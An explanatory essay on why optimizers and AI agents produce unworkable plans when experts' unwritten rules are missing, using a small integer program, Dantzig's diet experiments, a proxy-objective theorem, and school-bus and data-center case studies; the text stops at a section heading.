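# Eliciting the unwritten operational constraints of domain experts

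## What an unwritten constraint is and why optimizers break it

An unwritten constraint is a rule that experienced people in an operation follow, or expect others to follow, but that is missing from the specification given to the operation's planning software. Domain experts such as dispatchers, nurse managers and production planners work by many such rules and rarely have reason to mention them. This does little damage while people draw up the plans, but it becomes a problem when an organisation hands the planning to an optimizer. An optimizer is any system that searches for the best-scoring plan or action. It can be a mathematical solver or an AI agent, which is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions with tools, often over many steps. An optimizer follows only the rules in its specification, so it can return a plan that has an excellent score but that nobody can carry out,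 or that does harm when carried out.

Elicitation means getting such rules from people and putting them in a form that an optimizer can use. This has been a problem in operations research, the mathematics of planning and allocation, since the field's first years, and also in requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that establishes what a system has to do.

Some of the gap arises because models leave things out. *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023) gives the example of a transit model that represents a bus only by its capacity, route and fuel level. Such a model has no place for anything else a depot manager knows about the bus, such as that it overheats on the hill routes. The rest of the gap comes from a division of labour. *TACIT* (Bouscary, Molinaro and colleagues, 2026) describes how domain experts usually understand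 the operation while optimization specialists write the mathematics, and much of what the experts know never reaches the specialists. Having a language model write the mathematics from a text description does not close the gap, since a requirement missing from the description is unlikely to appear in the result.

### Motors and machines

Bouscary and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand. A manufacturer must decide how many motors to produce (x) and how many machines to assemble (y). These are the decision variables, the quantities a solver is free to set, and both must be whole numbers, zero or more. The objective is the quantity to maximize, here 2x + 5y, so each motor counts for 2 and each machine for 5. Constraints are conditions that every plan must meet. In this example, production capacity requires 2x + 3y ≤ 10, and handling requires x + y ≤ 4. The variables, objective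 and constraints together make up a formulation, and the plans that satisfy every constraint form the feasible set, which here contains thirteen plans.

The best of the thirteen plans is (0, 3), no motors and three machines, worth 15. But each machine needs a motor, and the formulation omits that constraint. The expert who sees the plan changes it to (2, 2), worth 14, which is the best plan once x ≥ y is added. That constraint rules out only four of the thirteen plans, including the one the solver returned.

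The correction alone does not reveal the rule. "Make at least one motor", "assemble no more than two machines", or valuing a motor at 4 with the constraints unchanged would also have turned (0, 3) into (2, 2). These explanations can be told apart only when the data change. If both limits double, to 20 and 8, the true rule gives four motors and four machines. "At least one motor" gives one motor and six machines, which repeats the original mistake of making fewer motors than machines. Getting to x ≥ y takes some understanding of what motors and machines are, which is why the TACIT method uses a language model as well as a solver.

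### A missing rule looks like a gain or like nothing

Write F for the set of plans that satisfy every rule, written and unwritten, and G for the set that satisfy the written ones. The argument takes two lines:

1. A plan that satisfies all the rules satisfies the written ones, so F lies inside G.
2. The best plan in F is therefore also available in G, so the best score over G is at least as high as the best score over F.

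When the objective is a cost to minimise, the same argument shows that leaving out a constraint can only lower the reported cost or leave it unchanged. Specialists use this fact deliberately. They solve a relaxation, which is a version of the problem with a larger feasible set, because it is easier and its answer gives a bound on the answer to the real problem. Laufer and colleagues warn about relaxations used without any formal account of how far they stray from the original. A formulation with a missing rule is an accidental relaxation, so it has no such account, and the people reading the result mistake the bound for a plan they can carry out.

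A higher score therefore cannot show that a plan breaks an unwritten constraint, because solvers also find plans inside F that beat the human ones. Suppose the factory's planner had been making two motors and two machines each week, worth 14, and the new solver reports 15. The reported gain is 7 per cent, but all of it comes from motors that do not exist.

Leaving out a rule raises the top score only when every top-scoring plan in G breaks that rule. If several plans tie for the top score and only some of them obey the rule, the solver may return one that breaks it, with no rise in the score. If the plan it returns happens to obey the missing rule, that plan is the right answer and the omission does no harm.

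This also explains why most omissions are harmless. A factory has countless unwritten rules, such as not assembling machines underwater, and nearly all of them can be left out of the formulation. The ones that matter are those that would bind, meaning that they hold with equality at the best plan and so limit what the optimizer can do. For a linear program, in which the objective and constraints are all linear and fractions are allowed, this can be proved by contradiction. Suppose the missing rule has slack at the best plan in F, but dropping the rule makes a better plan available. A small enough step from the first plan towards the better one raises the score and stays within the missing rule's slack. It also satisfies the written constraints, because the feasible set of a linear program contains every point on the line between two feasible plans. The step therefore reaches a plan in F that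 scores higher than the best plan in F, which is a contradiction.

This argument fails when the variables must be whole numbers, because no arbitrarily small step is possible. The rule "Make at least one motor" has slack at (2, 2), which makes two motors, but removing the rule changes the solution to (0, 3), which makes none. A cruder test works in every case. It involves solving the problem without the rule and checking whether the answer breaks it, so someone has to know the rule to run the test.

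Whether a rule binds also depends on prices and capacities, which change. If a motor is worth 4 rather than 2, the faulty formulation returns (2, 2), which is two machines and the motors to go in them. It could return that plan for years, but once the value of a motor drops back to 2, the plan contains no motors, even though nobody has changed the constraints.

### Corners and extremes

If the motor example allows fractions, the feasible set is a four-sided figure with corners at (0, 0), (4, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 3⅓), where the objective equals 0, 8, 14 and 16⅔ respectively. No other feasible point can beat the best corner. Any point that is not a corner lies between two other feasible points. Because the objective is linear, its value at that point is a weighted average of its values at the two ends, so at least one end is as good or better. Repeatedly moving to the better end eventually leads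 to a corner. The simplex method, the standard algorithm for linear programs, moves from corner to corner until no neighbouring corner has a higher value.

A corner is a place where many constraints are tight at once, and in sizable problems most of the tight ones are requirements that quantities not go below zero. George Dantzig, who invented the simplex method, describes its first large test in a memoir, *The Diet Problem* (1990). In the autumn of 1947, Jack Laderman of the National Bureau of Standards had nine clerks with desk calculators find the cheapest adequate diet from data assembled by the economist George Stigler. The problem had 9 equations and 77 unknowns, and took about 120 man-days to solve. The cheapest diet cost $39.69 a year, 24 cents less than the one Stigler had found with a clever rule of thumb. A corner solution to a problem of that shape has at most nine quantities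 above zero, so at least 68 of the 77 foods were absent from the diet, whether or not anyone would want to eat only the others. The equations did not require the variety that a cook would supply without thinking about it.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell made the general point in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). If an objective depends on only some of the variables, the optimizer "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". Quantities go to extremes when they compete with the objective for capacity, time or money, because cutting them frees something the objective can use. Changing a quantity that is unrelated to the objective and shares no resource with it gains nothing, so the solver need not push it to an extreme. In the factory, motors use up capacity, but the number of spare motors, x − y, appears nowhere in the formulation. At (0, 3) it is −3, the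 lowest value in any of the thirteen plans.

### Dantzig's diet

Dantzig later tried the experiment on himself. In the early 1950s he was at the RAND Corporation in Santa Monica, his doctor had told him to lose weight, and he decided to let a linear program choose his food. He capped calories at under 1,500 a day. Because diets leave people hungry, he had the program maximise the feeling of fullness, which he measured as the weight of each food minus the weight of the water in it. The program ran on RAND's IBM 701 with data on more than 500 foods. His colleague Ray Fulkerson thought this was mad because people solve such models to make schedules for others to follow, not for themselves.

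The first diet was odd but conceivable, except that it included 500 gallons of vinegar. The data source listed vinegar as a weak acid with a water content of zero, so every ounce counted towards fullness. Dantzig decided that vinegar was not a food and ran the program again. The new diet included 200 bouillon cubes a day. He tried four of them in a cup of hot water for breakfast, had to spit it out, and called his doctor to ask why the nutritional requirements set no limit on salt. The doctor said that none was necessary, because most people had enough sense not to consume too much. Dantzig limited the cubes to three and got two pounds of bran a day. His wife, Anne, doubted he would reach the hospital after eating that much bran, so she had him limit that too. The next menu was almost the same, but with two pounds of blackstrap molasses instead of the bran. Anne then put him on her own diet,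 which used the better ideas from the printouts, and he lost 22 pounds.

Dantzig wrote this down some four decades afterwards and the story has the polish of one told many times, so the quantities are best taken as his recollection. It is still a useful case because the failures differ in kind. The vinegar came from a wrong number in the data, and correcting the entry would have dealt with it. With the bouillon every number may have been right. What was missing was a rule, and the doctor's reply is about as clear an account as exists of how a rule comes to be missing: everybody who had ever used the nutritional requirements already had the sense that the requirements left out. The molasses shows what happens after a hasty repair. Dantzig limited bran, but the objection was to something bran does in quantity, and a food with similar nutritional contents was waiting at the next corner. (He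 also writes that the limit on bouillon cubes was how upper bounds on variables in linear programming began, which if true makes a standard feature of the field a patch for one man's missing common sense.)

### When the objective leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that, under certain conditions, outcomes like those in the diet and motor examples are unavoidable. In their model, the world has L attributes, and a person's utility U rises with every one of them. Raising any attribute uses up some of a resource limit C, so the attributes cannot all be high together. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The person gives a machine a proxy objective that depends on only some of the attributes, and the machine increases the proxy as far as it can.

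Their first result is that if this process settles, every attribute left out of the proxy ends at its floor. The proof generalizes the spare-motors argument. If an omitted attribute were above its floor, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resource to raise an attribute in the proxy. The proxy would then rise, so the process could not have settled. They note that this outcome need not be bad, since the floor may be tolerable.

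The main theorem gives a condition under which fully optimizing an incomplete proxy can leave a person badly off. The condition is that, for every utility level u, the states that are both achievable and worth at least u form a compact set, which here means that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than u. If this holds, then for any u, however low, any incomplete proxy, and any attribute the proxy omits, there is a threshold such that, if the attribute's floor lies below it, fully optimizing the proxy with any algorithm leaves the person with utility of u or less.

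Diminishing returns are the natural way to meet the condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that it holds if U and C are each a sum of separate terms, one per attribute, the utility gained per unit of resource spent on an attribute keeps falling towards zero as the attribute grows, and the resource needed for each further unit of an attribute never gets close to zero. Their example is a recommendation system whose designers care about ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares may not exceed 100. The best achievable total is 20, with 5 of each. If the system is told to maximise only revenue plus engagement, the optimum puts about 7.1 into each of those and nothing into the others. The proxy rises from 10 to 14.1, and the true total falls from 20 to 14.1.

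The guarantee of harm depends on each assumption. Without compactness, for example, two attributes may trade one for one in both utility and resources, so a machine that puts everything into the first makes the second collapse but leaves the person exactly as well off as before. Whenever compactness fails, a machine can drive some incomplete proxy to its maximum while true utility keeps returning to an acceptable level. If the omitted attribute does not draw on the shared resource, nothing pushes it down. If its floor is high, the loss stops there, as in the recommendation example, where taking diversity below zero would free no further room. If the machine stops early, there may be no loss. In the paper's run of the recommendation example, which starts from a ranking rich in diversity and well-being, true utility climbs for a while before it falls.

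The theorem concerns objectives with missing attributes, while the motor problem has a missing constraint, but the two are closely related. A constraint is a lower limit that somebody has written down. Adding x ≥ y to the formulation raises the lower limit on spare motors from −3 to 0, and the solver can still drive the number down to that limit without hurting anyone. The size of the harm does not carry over, because a factory's week has a finite number of possible plans and the result cannot be "arbitrarily bad". The theorem is therefore a guide to the direction in which an optimizer pushes, not to how much damage it will do. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also propose remedies, chiefly holding the omitted attributes constant and letting people revise the proxy at intervals.

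### Disruptions, preferences and secrets

Only some differences between a solver's plan and what people end up doing point to an unwritten constraint. *Learning Implicit Feasibility Constraints for Real-World Routing and Scheduling* (Abdellaoui, Boufous and colleagues, 2026) studies log-truck routing for a Canadian forestry company, where planners regularly alter the computed routes by hand before any truck leaves. Some alterations follow rules that the planners apply every time, and these rules often make the set of workable routes much smaller than the set the software allows. Other alterations respond to disruptions, such as a road closure or a loader breakdown, that will not recur in the same form. Writing such a disruption into the formulation as a rule would leave the firm worse off. Recurrence is the sign of an unwritten constraint, but a single altered plan cannot show it.

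Preferences are harder to separate from constraints. Bouscary and colleagues describe a delivery company that minimises total distance plus a fixed penalty for every vehicle whose route exceeds a certain mileage. The mileage limit is a soft constraint, which a plan may break by incurring the penalty, so a long route is acceptable if it saves enough distance elsewhere. No saving makes it acceptable to ship a machine with no motor. One way to tell the two apart is to ask the expert what would justify an exception, and see whether they can name a large enough saving. The difference hardly matters to the optimizer when the rule is missing. Leaving out the penalty lowers the objective value of every plan or leaves it unchanged, so a missing preference makes the result look better than it is, as a missing constraint does. The definition of a relaxation that Laufer and colleagues use covers both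 cases, since it allows the feasible set to grow and the objective to drop.

Some experts know a rule and could state it, but keep quiet. *Unknown knowns* (2011), a panel paper on requirements engineering, lists deliberate withholding for some perceived personal advantage as one of four ways in which an analyst fails to learn what a customer knows. In the others, the customer does not see that the knowledge has any value, tries to pass it on but cannot find the words, or does not realise there is anything to pass on. The paper counts all four as tacit knowledge under one definition or another. Harry Collins, a sociologist of science at Cardiff, also includes concealment in his list in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (2000), but separates it from the rest as a matter of logistics or intent. His distinction is more useful for anyone trying to complete a formulation. A constraint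 is missing whether the expert hid it or overlooked it, but a dispatcher who is protecting an advantage has a reason not to answer, and a better-phrased question does not remove that reason.

Experts usually leave constraints unstated for more ordinary reasons. Collins uses the term "mismatched salience" for when the expert does not realise that the other person needs to be told something and the other person does not know what to ask. His example is a measurement of how slowly vibrations die away in a sapphire crystal. A Moscow group had reported very high values for some twenty years, and no laboratory elsewhere came close to them until the summer of 1999, after a Moscow physicist had come to work with a team in Glasgow. By watching him, the Glasgow group learned, among other things, to hang the crystal on a much shorter thread. A published diagram had already shown the short thread, but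 readers could easily take it for a schematic drawing.

People leave things out because doing so normally works. Gervasi, Gacitua and colleagues observe in *Unpacking tacit knowledge for requirements engineering* that speakers can communicate without spelling everything out when they share an understanding, and that confusion follows when they turn out not to share it. Dantzig's doctor was speaking to a man who knew what salt tastes like, but the IBM 701 had only a column of nutrients to work from.

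A smaller class of rules can't be put into words at all. "We can know more than we can tell," wrote the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi in *The Tacit Dimension*. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, points out that a cyclist may ride perfectly well with no idea, or an entirely wrong idea, of how he keeps his balance. People pick a familiar face out of a crowd although any description they could give would fit millions of others. Similarly, a dispatcher may correctly see that a route sheet will go wrong but be mistaken about why. Other unwritten constraints are easy to state, such as a machine's need for a motor or a limit on salt. None of these works counts how many operational rules are merely unsaid and how many are unsayable, but the constraints whose omission causes damage in this literature tend to be easy to put into words once somebody has seen the plan.

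### Last week's plan

Human planners also work from incomplete instructions, but they seldom schedule machines without motors. This is partly because they have common sense and partly because they typically start from last week's plan and change only what has to change. Last week's plan ran, so it satisfied every rule that mattered that week, including those nobody has ever written down, and a small edit to it will usually satisfy them too.

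The motor problem shows how strong this protection can be. Suppose a planner has the faulty formulation, which omits x ≥ y, and doesn't know what a motor is for. It starts from (2, 2) and can raise or lower each number by at most one. Every such change either breaks a written constraint or lowers the score, so the planner stays at (2, 2) and never breaks the missing rule. Reaching (0, 3) requires dropping two motors and adding a machine in a single move, which no one editing last week's plan would think to try. A solver, however, is built to find the best plan in the whole feasible set, however far it is from anything the factory has done. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell have a similar result. If the proxy covers the attributes that matter most in the current state, and the optimizer puts to use whatever it sacrifices, then within some region around that state any gain on the proxy is also a real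 gain.

Abdellaoui and colleagues point out that planners who work this way make their changes locally and under time pressure, without seeing the whole problem, and that quality varies from one planner to the next. A factory that only edits last week's plan will also miss good plans that are very different from it, and firms buy solvers to find those plans.

The protection also depends on the starting plan being sound, and installing an optimizer replaces the starting plan. Bouscary and colleagues assume that, in practice, the solver's output becomes the default and people depart from it only for something strictly better. If the same cautious planner starts at (0, 3), this time knowing that machines need motors, and can again change each number by at most one, the only plans within reach that satisfy the written constraints are (0, 2) and (1, 2). Both are still short of motors.

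## Signs that a working model is missing a rule

Because nothing in a solver's output marks a missing rule, most of the evidence comes from what people do with the plan. In a system already in use, a reviewer should look for:

- planners who edit the plans by hand every day
- recommendations that people receive and quietly ignore
- an improvement over the old plans that is too large to believe
- drivers, nurses or machine operators who say they cannot carry out the plan

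All of these also occur where no rule is missing, so each is a reason to investigate and settles nothing alone.

People who build optimization models expect the first version to lack something. For *It Was a Magical Box* (2025), Lawless, Schoeffer and Udell interviewed 15 of them, from fields including manufacturing, logistics, healthcare and defence, about projects they had worked on. An analyst with more than ten years' experience, now in transportation, said that from the customer's standpoint, "99% of the time, something was not included in the model." The customer rejects the plan, the analyst replies that nobody mentioned the problem, and the model has to change. Others described first briefs that were vague or contradictory, and knowledge scattered among managers, engineers and users who disagreed. The people with hands-on knowledge could be the hardest to reach. One consultant said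 that clients sometimes ask for optimization when they need to change how the business works.

The 99 per cent is a figure of speech. Six of the 15 participants were doctoral students, and the researchers found six through personal connections. Lawless and colleagues heard only from the model builders, and a customer accused of not mentioning something might remember the conversation differently.

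### Edits and refusals

Organisations can learn from recording when experts reject a recommendation, as Microsoft has in its data centers. Managers there decide where to put each new rack, a steel frame of servers that stays in place once installed. *Online Rack Placement in Large-Scale Data Centers* (Baxi, Cummings and colleagues, 2025) describes software that recommends a position, which the manager can accept or reject. A three-month pilot in 13 data centers, begun at the end of 2021, first exposed gaps in the software's data, which did not show that some rooms were unavailable or that some rows were already reserved. The team then added a form for managers to explain why they had rejected a placement.

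The managers gave very different kinds of answers. Some cited requirements of Microsoft's engineering groups that the model lacked, which is the clearest case of an unwritten constraint. Some wanted the electrical load better balanced, which is closer to a preference. "Already reserved" generally meant bad data, and "better space packing" meant the manager saw a chance to use a small pocket of space. Merely counting overrides, the changes people make to recommended plans before carrying them out, would not have distinguished these reasons.

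Engineering requirements accounted for over 40 per cent of rejections in the last quarter of 2022. By the second quarter of 2023, after the team had built many of them into the model, the share was below 20 per cent, and total rejections had fallen too. Managers accepted 35 per cent of recommendations in April 2023 and over 60 per cent in July. The added rules probably explain only part of the improvement, since managers were also getting used to the tool and a June update added support for a previously unsupported type of data center. Even in the early months, racks ended up in the recommended room 80 to 90 per cent of the time, which suggests that much of what the software was missing concerned where in the room a rack should go.

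When an expert rejects a recommendation, the expert may be mistaken or the model may be missing a rule. Baxi and colleagues compared 49 data centers over 11 months and estimated that full adoption of the recommendations, compared with none, would reduce the growth in stranded power (capacity that no free position can use) by about three percentage points. That result could mean the managers' rejections were mistakes, but a rejection that enforces a missing rule will also tend to look bad on the measured objective, as the expert's correction did in the motor example. The comparison cannot separate these two explanations, and it is also observational.

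Some organisations plan for hand edits. Route Fifty (2019) reported that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) computed bus routes for Boston's schools that served as a base for the human routers to tweak. The researchers called the routers' dealings with drivers, principals and parents irreplaceable. Edits of this sort are weak evidence that the model is missing a rule. Edits that recur for the same reason, as some of the log-truck planners' alterations did, are the ones to investigate.

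Overrides are hardest to interpret when users give no reason for them. Gorman (2026), in *The Fifth Column*, a retrospective by a former editor of a leading journal of applied operations research, argues that a system is useless by the time overrides are frequent and unexplained. Users who understand the model's logic can explain why a recommendation looks wrong and help find the flaw. Other users can tell only that something feels off, so they either follow the system blindly or override whatever surprises them. Blind following also makes a missing rule harder for the reviewer to detect, because the acceptance rate is high whether or not a rule is missing.

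### Gains that need an explanation

In August 2023, the public schools of Louisville, Kentucky, opened with bus routes designed by the company AlphaRoute, and the bus service broke down on the first day. The district had cut its routes from 730 to 600. *AI bus route fail* (2023), a blog post, says a cut of over 15 per cent was bound to be a major problem because the average route would have to grow and some would grow much more.

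The size of the cut cannot be the whole explanation, however, because Boston's planned cut was almost the same. Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019) report in *From School Buses to Start Times* that their algorithm could serve Boston with 530 buses where the manual plan used 650, a reduction of 18 per cent. Louisville's reduction was also 18 per cent. In both cities each remaining bus or route would have to do about 22 per cent more work unless something else changed, so the useful question is what changed.

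Much of Boston's solution was to reuse buses more efficiently. The algorithm prepares several routings for each school and picks the combination that lets buses move most easily from one school to the next. In tests, choosing between two routings per school improved performance by 20 per cent. The city was also cautious, removing only 50 buses in the first year. The average ride stayed at about 23 minutes, but we can't tell from that how the full cut would have gone.

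In Louisville, some of the gain came from the inputs. The district later hired the consultancy Prismatic Services, whose *An Assessment of the Transportation Program and the Transportation Activities* compares the district's answers to AlphaRoute's questions with the figures AlphaRoute recorded. The district had answered "60?" for the seconds to allow per stop and "10?" for the seconds per student boarding. AlphaRoute recorded 30 and 5. On a run with 15 stops and 50 students, the bus would stand for over 23 minutes by the district's figures and under 12 by AlphaRoute's. A bus that makes three such runs in a morning gains 35 minutes that exist only in the model. The margin for arriving before the opening bell also shrank from 15–20 minutes to 5, which is too short for students who eat breakfast at school. However, AlphaRoute assumed fewer students per bus than the district had, which made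 it harder to reduce the number of buses.

The district also allowed buses to drop students off up to 40 minutes before the first bell and collect them up to 40 minutes after the last. Some staff told Prismatic Services they thought they had made clear that this was only for exceptional cases. If so, that restriction was the missing rule. AlphaRoute's drafts treated the 40 minutes as generally acceptable, and the final schedule used them widely.

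Some checks can be done without deploying the model. Brown and Rosenthal (2008), in *Optimization Tradecraft*, draw on hundreds of projects, many of them military, and recommend putting a limit on every decision and testing it with simple ratios. If a model implies that the world's annual steel output would make 2.1 cars, or ten trillion, then either the data or the description of how cars use steel is wrong.

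Brown and Rosenthal also advise modellers to interpret the dual values of a linear program. A constraint's dual value is the amount by which the best score would rise if the constraint were one unit looser. In the motor example with fractions allowed, the faulty formulation makes 3⅓ machines and no motors. An extra unit of production capacity is then worth 1⅔, and an extra unit of handling is worth nothing. But the factory's usual plan of two motors and two machines uses all the handling capacity. A foreman who sees handling full every week would find a value of zero very odd, and could say so before anyone built a machine without a motor. Brown and Rosenthal write that a problem whose dual makes no sense "needs more attention before you are ready to use it". They are much more critical of textbook sensitivity analysis, which uses the same numbers to predict how a plan will respond to changes.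 They would instead solve the model again, many times.

### Warnings from the people who run the plan

Louisville had plenty of warning that its bus routes would cause problems. Louisville Public Media (2023) quoted the drivers' union president as saying that drivers had told officials so before term. In Prismatic Services' survey, 77 per cent of principals recalled having "many concerns" when they first saw the routes. They answered about four months after the breakdown, so hindsight may have exaggerated the concerns they remembered. Stronger evidence comes from several days before opening, when district leaders had a list of more than 70 schools where they expected buses to be 20 to 30 minutes late. According to Louisville Public Media (2024), the audit also found that AlphaRoute had overlooked stops for almost two whole schools, and that the district had to add several thousand stops.

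In Louisville Public Media's *JCPS, AlphaRoute push back against transportation auditor* (2024), AlphaRoute's chief executive calls some of the audit's findings untrue, and a senior district official accuses the lead auditor of "patently false" assertions. The district introduced a new school-choice plan and new start times on the same day as the routes, so even a complete list of routing rules might not have prevented its problems.

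Infeasibility can also mean that a formulation has too many rules. Brown and Rosenthal find that guidance from senior executives often reaches modellers as orders, and that a model that enforces every order literally has no feasible plan. They recommend making every constraint soft. The solver then returns a plan and a list of the rules it breaks, and a manager can decide whether a phone call to a supplier would solve the problem.

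### Boston's start times

The Boston team's next project was to choose when each school should start. Start times affect bus costs because a bus can serve several schools in a morning only if they start at different times. Boston had set its times in 1990 and barely changed them since, and elementary schools in wealthier neighbourhoods tended to start later. The new plan was meant to control bus costs, let high school students start later, get young children home before dark, protect special education programmes and share the preferred start times more equally. The Boston School Committee approved the policy unanimously in December 2017.

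Then families saw the times for their own schools. *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019), by the law professor Ellen Goodman in The Regulatory Review, reports that the plan changed the times of 84 per cent of schools, some by two hours or more. Some elementary schools moved from 9:30 to 7:15. Parents with children at different schools faced up to three bus schedules, and others worried about lost sleep, the cost of after-school care, and teenagers finishing too late for jobs. More than 8,000 people signed a petition. About two weeks after the vote, the district shelved the plan, giving up savings of as much as $15 million a year, but kept the new bus routes.

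One explanation is that the formulation lacked rules that families took for granted. Ito, in *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, says the researchers could have added constraints to prevent extreme cases, such as schools that let children out at 1:30 in the afternoon. Goodman suggests giving more weight to stability, especially for families with children at several schools. Nine years before the Boston plan, Brown and Rosenthal wrote that a model that leaves out the plan already in force can recommend something "completely, needlessly different", and that the sponsor will then lose faith in it. They recommend making the existing plan an input and limiting the changes, for example by capping the number of schools that move. This restores some of the protection against needless change that human planners get from starting with last week's plan.

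Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026) explain the failure differently in *Let's Have a Conversation*, a later paper on the same kind of problem. They write that the Boston attempt failed because stakeholders felt excluded from the process. Martin was on the Boston team, so he is partly judging his own project. Although the consultation reached about 10,000 people and included 17 community meetings, Goodman notes that it had not made clear how the changes would affect students' schedules and had given families no chance to try out the model.

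The two explanations call for different fixes. A constraint that rules out a 1:30 dismissal would satisfy parents who object to that time, whoever drew up the schedule, but no change to the model would satisfy parents who object to having had no say. Some parents were losing a good start time to somebody else, and neither a new constraint nor a better meeting would fix that. Nobody seems to have rerun the Boston model with the suggested rules and shown families the result, so how much of the anger each explanation accounts for is unknown.

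A model can also lack a rule because the people who would have raised it were left out. The researchers noticed that most of the protesters were white, although only about 15 per cent of families in the school system are. But two civil rights organisations, the NAACP and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights and Economic Justice, also opposed the plan. They objected to the schedule itself, arguing that poorer households had less flexibility to adjust. The district's survey on start times was poorly suited to detecting this objection because, as Bertsimas and colleagues show, schools with more disadvantaged students had lower response rates.

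Some of the missing rules were already known. Ito reports that the researchers and the district knew from surveys that some families in every school would dislike any change. Goodman points out that more stability would also have meant less equity. Boston's problem was therefore partly a dispute over priorities, which better elicitation would have raised earlier but not resolved.

### San Francisco

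In December 2020, San Francisco's school district asked Arthur Delarue, another of the Boston researchers, for help with its own start times. A new California law required later starts for older students, and the district's schools were using as many as 18 start times. Delarue, Lian and Martin (2024) describe the project in *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*.

The team changed the process more than the mathematics. According to UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue teaches, they replaced the detailed bus model with a rougher one that produced a schedule in tens of seconds, compared with 30 minutes in Boston. They narrowed the possibilities to a few thousand schedules that kept bus costs manageable, and set up a Google spreadsheet where officials could tick boxes to impose constraints and see the best schedules that remained. The team wanted to offer many good enough schedules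 and leave the choice to people who knew the district.

In an abstract for *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, Lian describes a chicken-and-egg problem. The officials understand the objectives and constraints but need the researchers to solve for a schedule, and the researchers need the officials to explain the policy. When every new constraint has to pass through a researcher, each side spends much of its time waiting for the other. The team's mathematical model implies that making the two sides less dependent on each other matters more than making either one faster. An official looking for missing rules will therefore probably test far more objections if each test takes a minute than if it must wait for the next meeting.

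By April 2021 the district had chosen new start times of 7:50, 8:40 or 9:30 for all 133 schools, and it saved over $5 million a year on transport. The schedule also lined up the finishing times of many neighbouring elementary schools so that teachers could attend training, a requirement that a model of bus costs would not contain. The researchers surveyed about 27,000 parents and staff in 2022, and a majority of those from elementary schools seemed to approve of the changes.

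This is good evidence that the process can work, but weaker evidence about what went wrong in Boston. San Francisco had a legal deadline, and its schools were teaching online in 2020–21, so families had less of a daily routine to defend. It is also unclear how far the project dealt with exclusion. Drossman and colleagues, who use a ten-school version of the problem to test AI agents in simulated conversations, say the tools let principals and parents explore the options, but the project's own abstract mentions only policymakers. If officials did most of the exploring, San Francisco mainly succeeded at finding rules, and families may have accepted the outcome for other reasons. In INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times*, Delarue says the barriers to later starts are "often political, not technical".

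### When a good system goes wrong

A model can pass every check at launch and still need a new rule later. Gorman built a forecasting and optimization system for a company whose formal audit found first-year savings of more than 20 times the development cost. The system ran without interruption for over two years, but it relied on an unstated assumption that capacity was scarce. When a recession made capacity plentiful, the forecasts were consistently too high, and nobody was monitoring them. The company had let Gorman go months earlier, and no one left could explain the recommendations, which years of added features had made harder to trace. Staff lost confidence, and the company shut the system down and went back to its old rules of thumb.

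Overrides would have been a late signal here, because by the time users distrusted the recommendations, they could no longer tell what was wrong with them. Gorman recommends listing the major assumptions before launch and testing how the output changes if each is wrong by 10 per cent, 50 per cent, or the most extreme plausible amount. After launch, Gorman recommends setting alerts for forecasts that keep missing in the same direction. This approach only works for assumptions that somebody has noticed, and evidently nobody had listed scarce capacity.

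Gorman wrote his account after the event and deliberately left out the industry, so nobody can check whether the warning signs were as visible then as they now seem to him. The account is still useful because descriptions of failure are rare. He argues that operations research publishes its successes but doesn't examine its failures, because neither the builders of a failed system nor the firms that paid for it have much reason to write about it. Brown and Rosenthal similarly complain that presentations for the Edelman award, a prize for applied work in the field, rarely discuss the failures along the way. The Boston paper is a mild example of this omission. Its abstract, dated January 2019, ends with the School Committee's unanimous approval of the new start times. The district had dropped them more than a year before, but the text states only that they "are being reviewed at the request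 of parent groups".

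## Interviewing and observing experts

Gorman's advice to list a system's assumptions before launch depends on people being able to produce the list. *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) tested a similar task, asking people to list their objectives for decisions that mattered to them, and found that people left out about half. An "objective" in the paper is anything a person wants from a decision, such as a convenient location. "Considerations" is a clearer word for these, because a solver's objective is a single quantity.

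In their first study, 62 MBA students imagined choosing a business school, as all of them had recently done. They wrote down every consideration they thought relevant. Then they saw a master list of 28, ticked the ones that mattered to them, and marked which of those they had already written down in some form. On average, they had written down 6.0 of the items they ticked, and recognised the other 7.6 as relevant only when they saw the list. When they ranked the items, 71 per cent had missed at least one of their own top five, and 10 per cent had missed the most important one.

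Students might rank their own ideas higher out of pride. In a second study, 70 executive MBA students therefore ranked the ideas a week later, when they were less likely to remember which were their own. The results were worse, with 79 per cent having missed one of their top five ideas and 35 per cent having missed the one they ranked first. In the third study, 28 students looking for a summer internship had a week to think, received a reminder during that week and were encouraged to consult other people. They still missed, on average, 7.9 of the 14.8 considerations they later ticked.

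Students in the third study seemed to care about the missed items they ticked, even though a long list may tempt people to tick things they don't care about. They rated those items 6.8 on average on a nine-point scale, compared with 7.4 for their own items and 2.9 for a decoy that the researchers had slipped in. Laziness doesn't explain the missed items well either, because the students in the first study who wrote the fewest items were not the ones who recognised the most new ones.

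Still, students choosing for themselves are not dispatchers, and a want is not a rule. Bond and colleagues also describe a case closer to an operation. In 1995 Keeney began helping Seagate Software, a new company assembled from about a dozen acquired firms, to work out what it was trying to achieve. He interviewed 12 executives separately for about an hour each, prompted them about customers, shareholders and other groups, and sent each a written list to correct. Together they named 39 objectives, and the managers agreed that the combined list was what the company wanted. The average executive had named 14 of them, or 36 per cent, and only one had named more than half. (The 36 per cent is not quite comparable with the students' figures, because the executives endorsed the 39 as a group and did not each tick the ones they cared about.)

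Bond and colleagues published which items each executive named, so we can calculate how many each extra interview adds. With the executives taken in random order, one interview yields an average of 14 of the 39 items, two yield 23, three yield 28 and six yield 35. If dispatchers are like executives, a firm that interviews only its best dispatcher will miss more than half of the constraints.

### The 70 per cent figure

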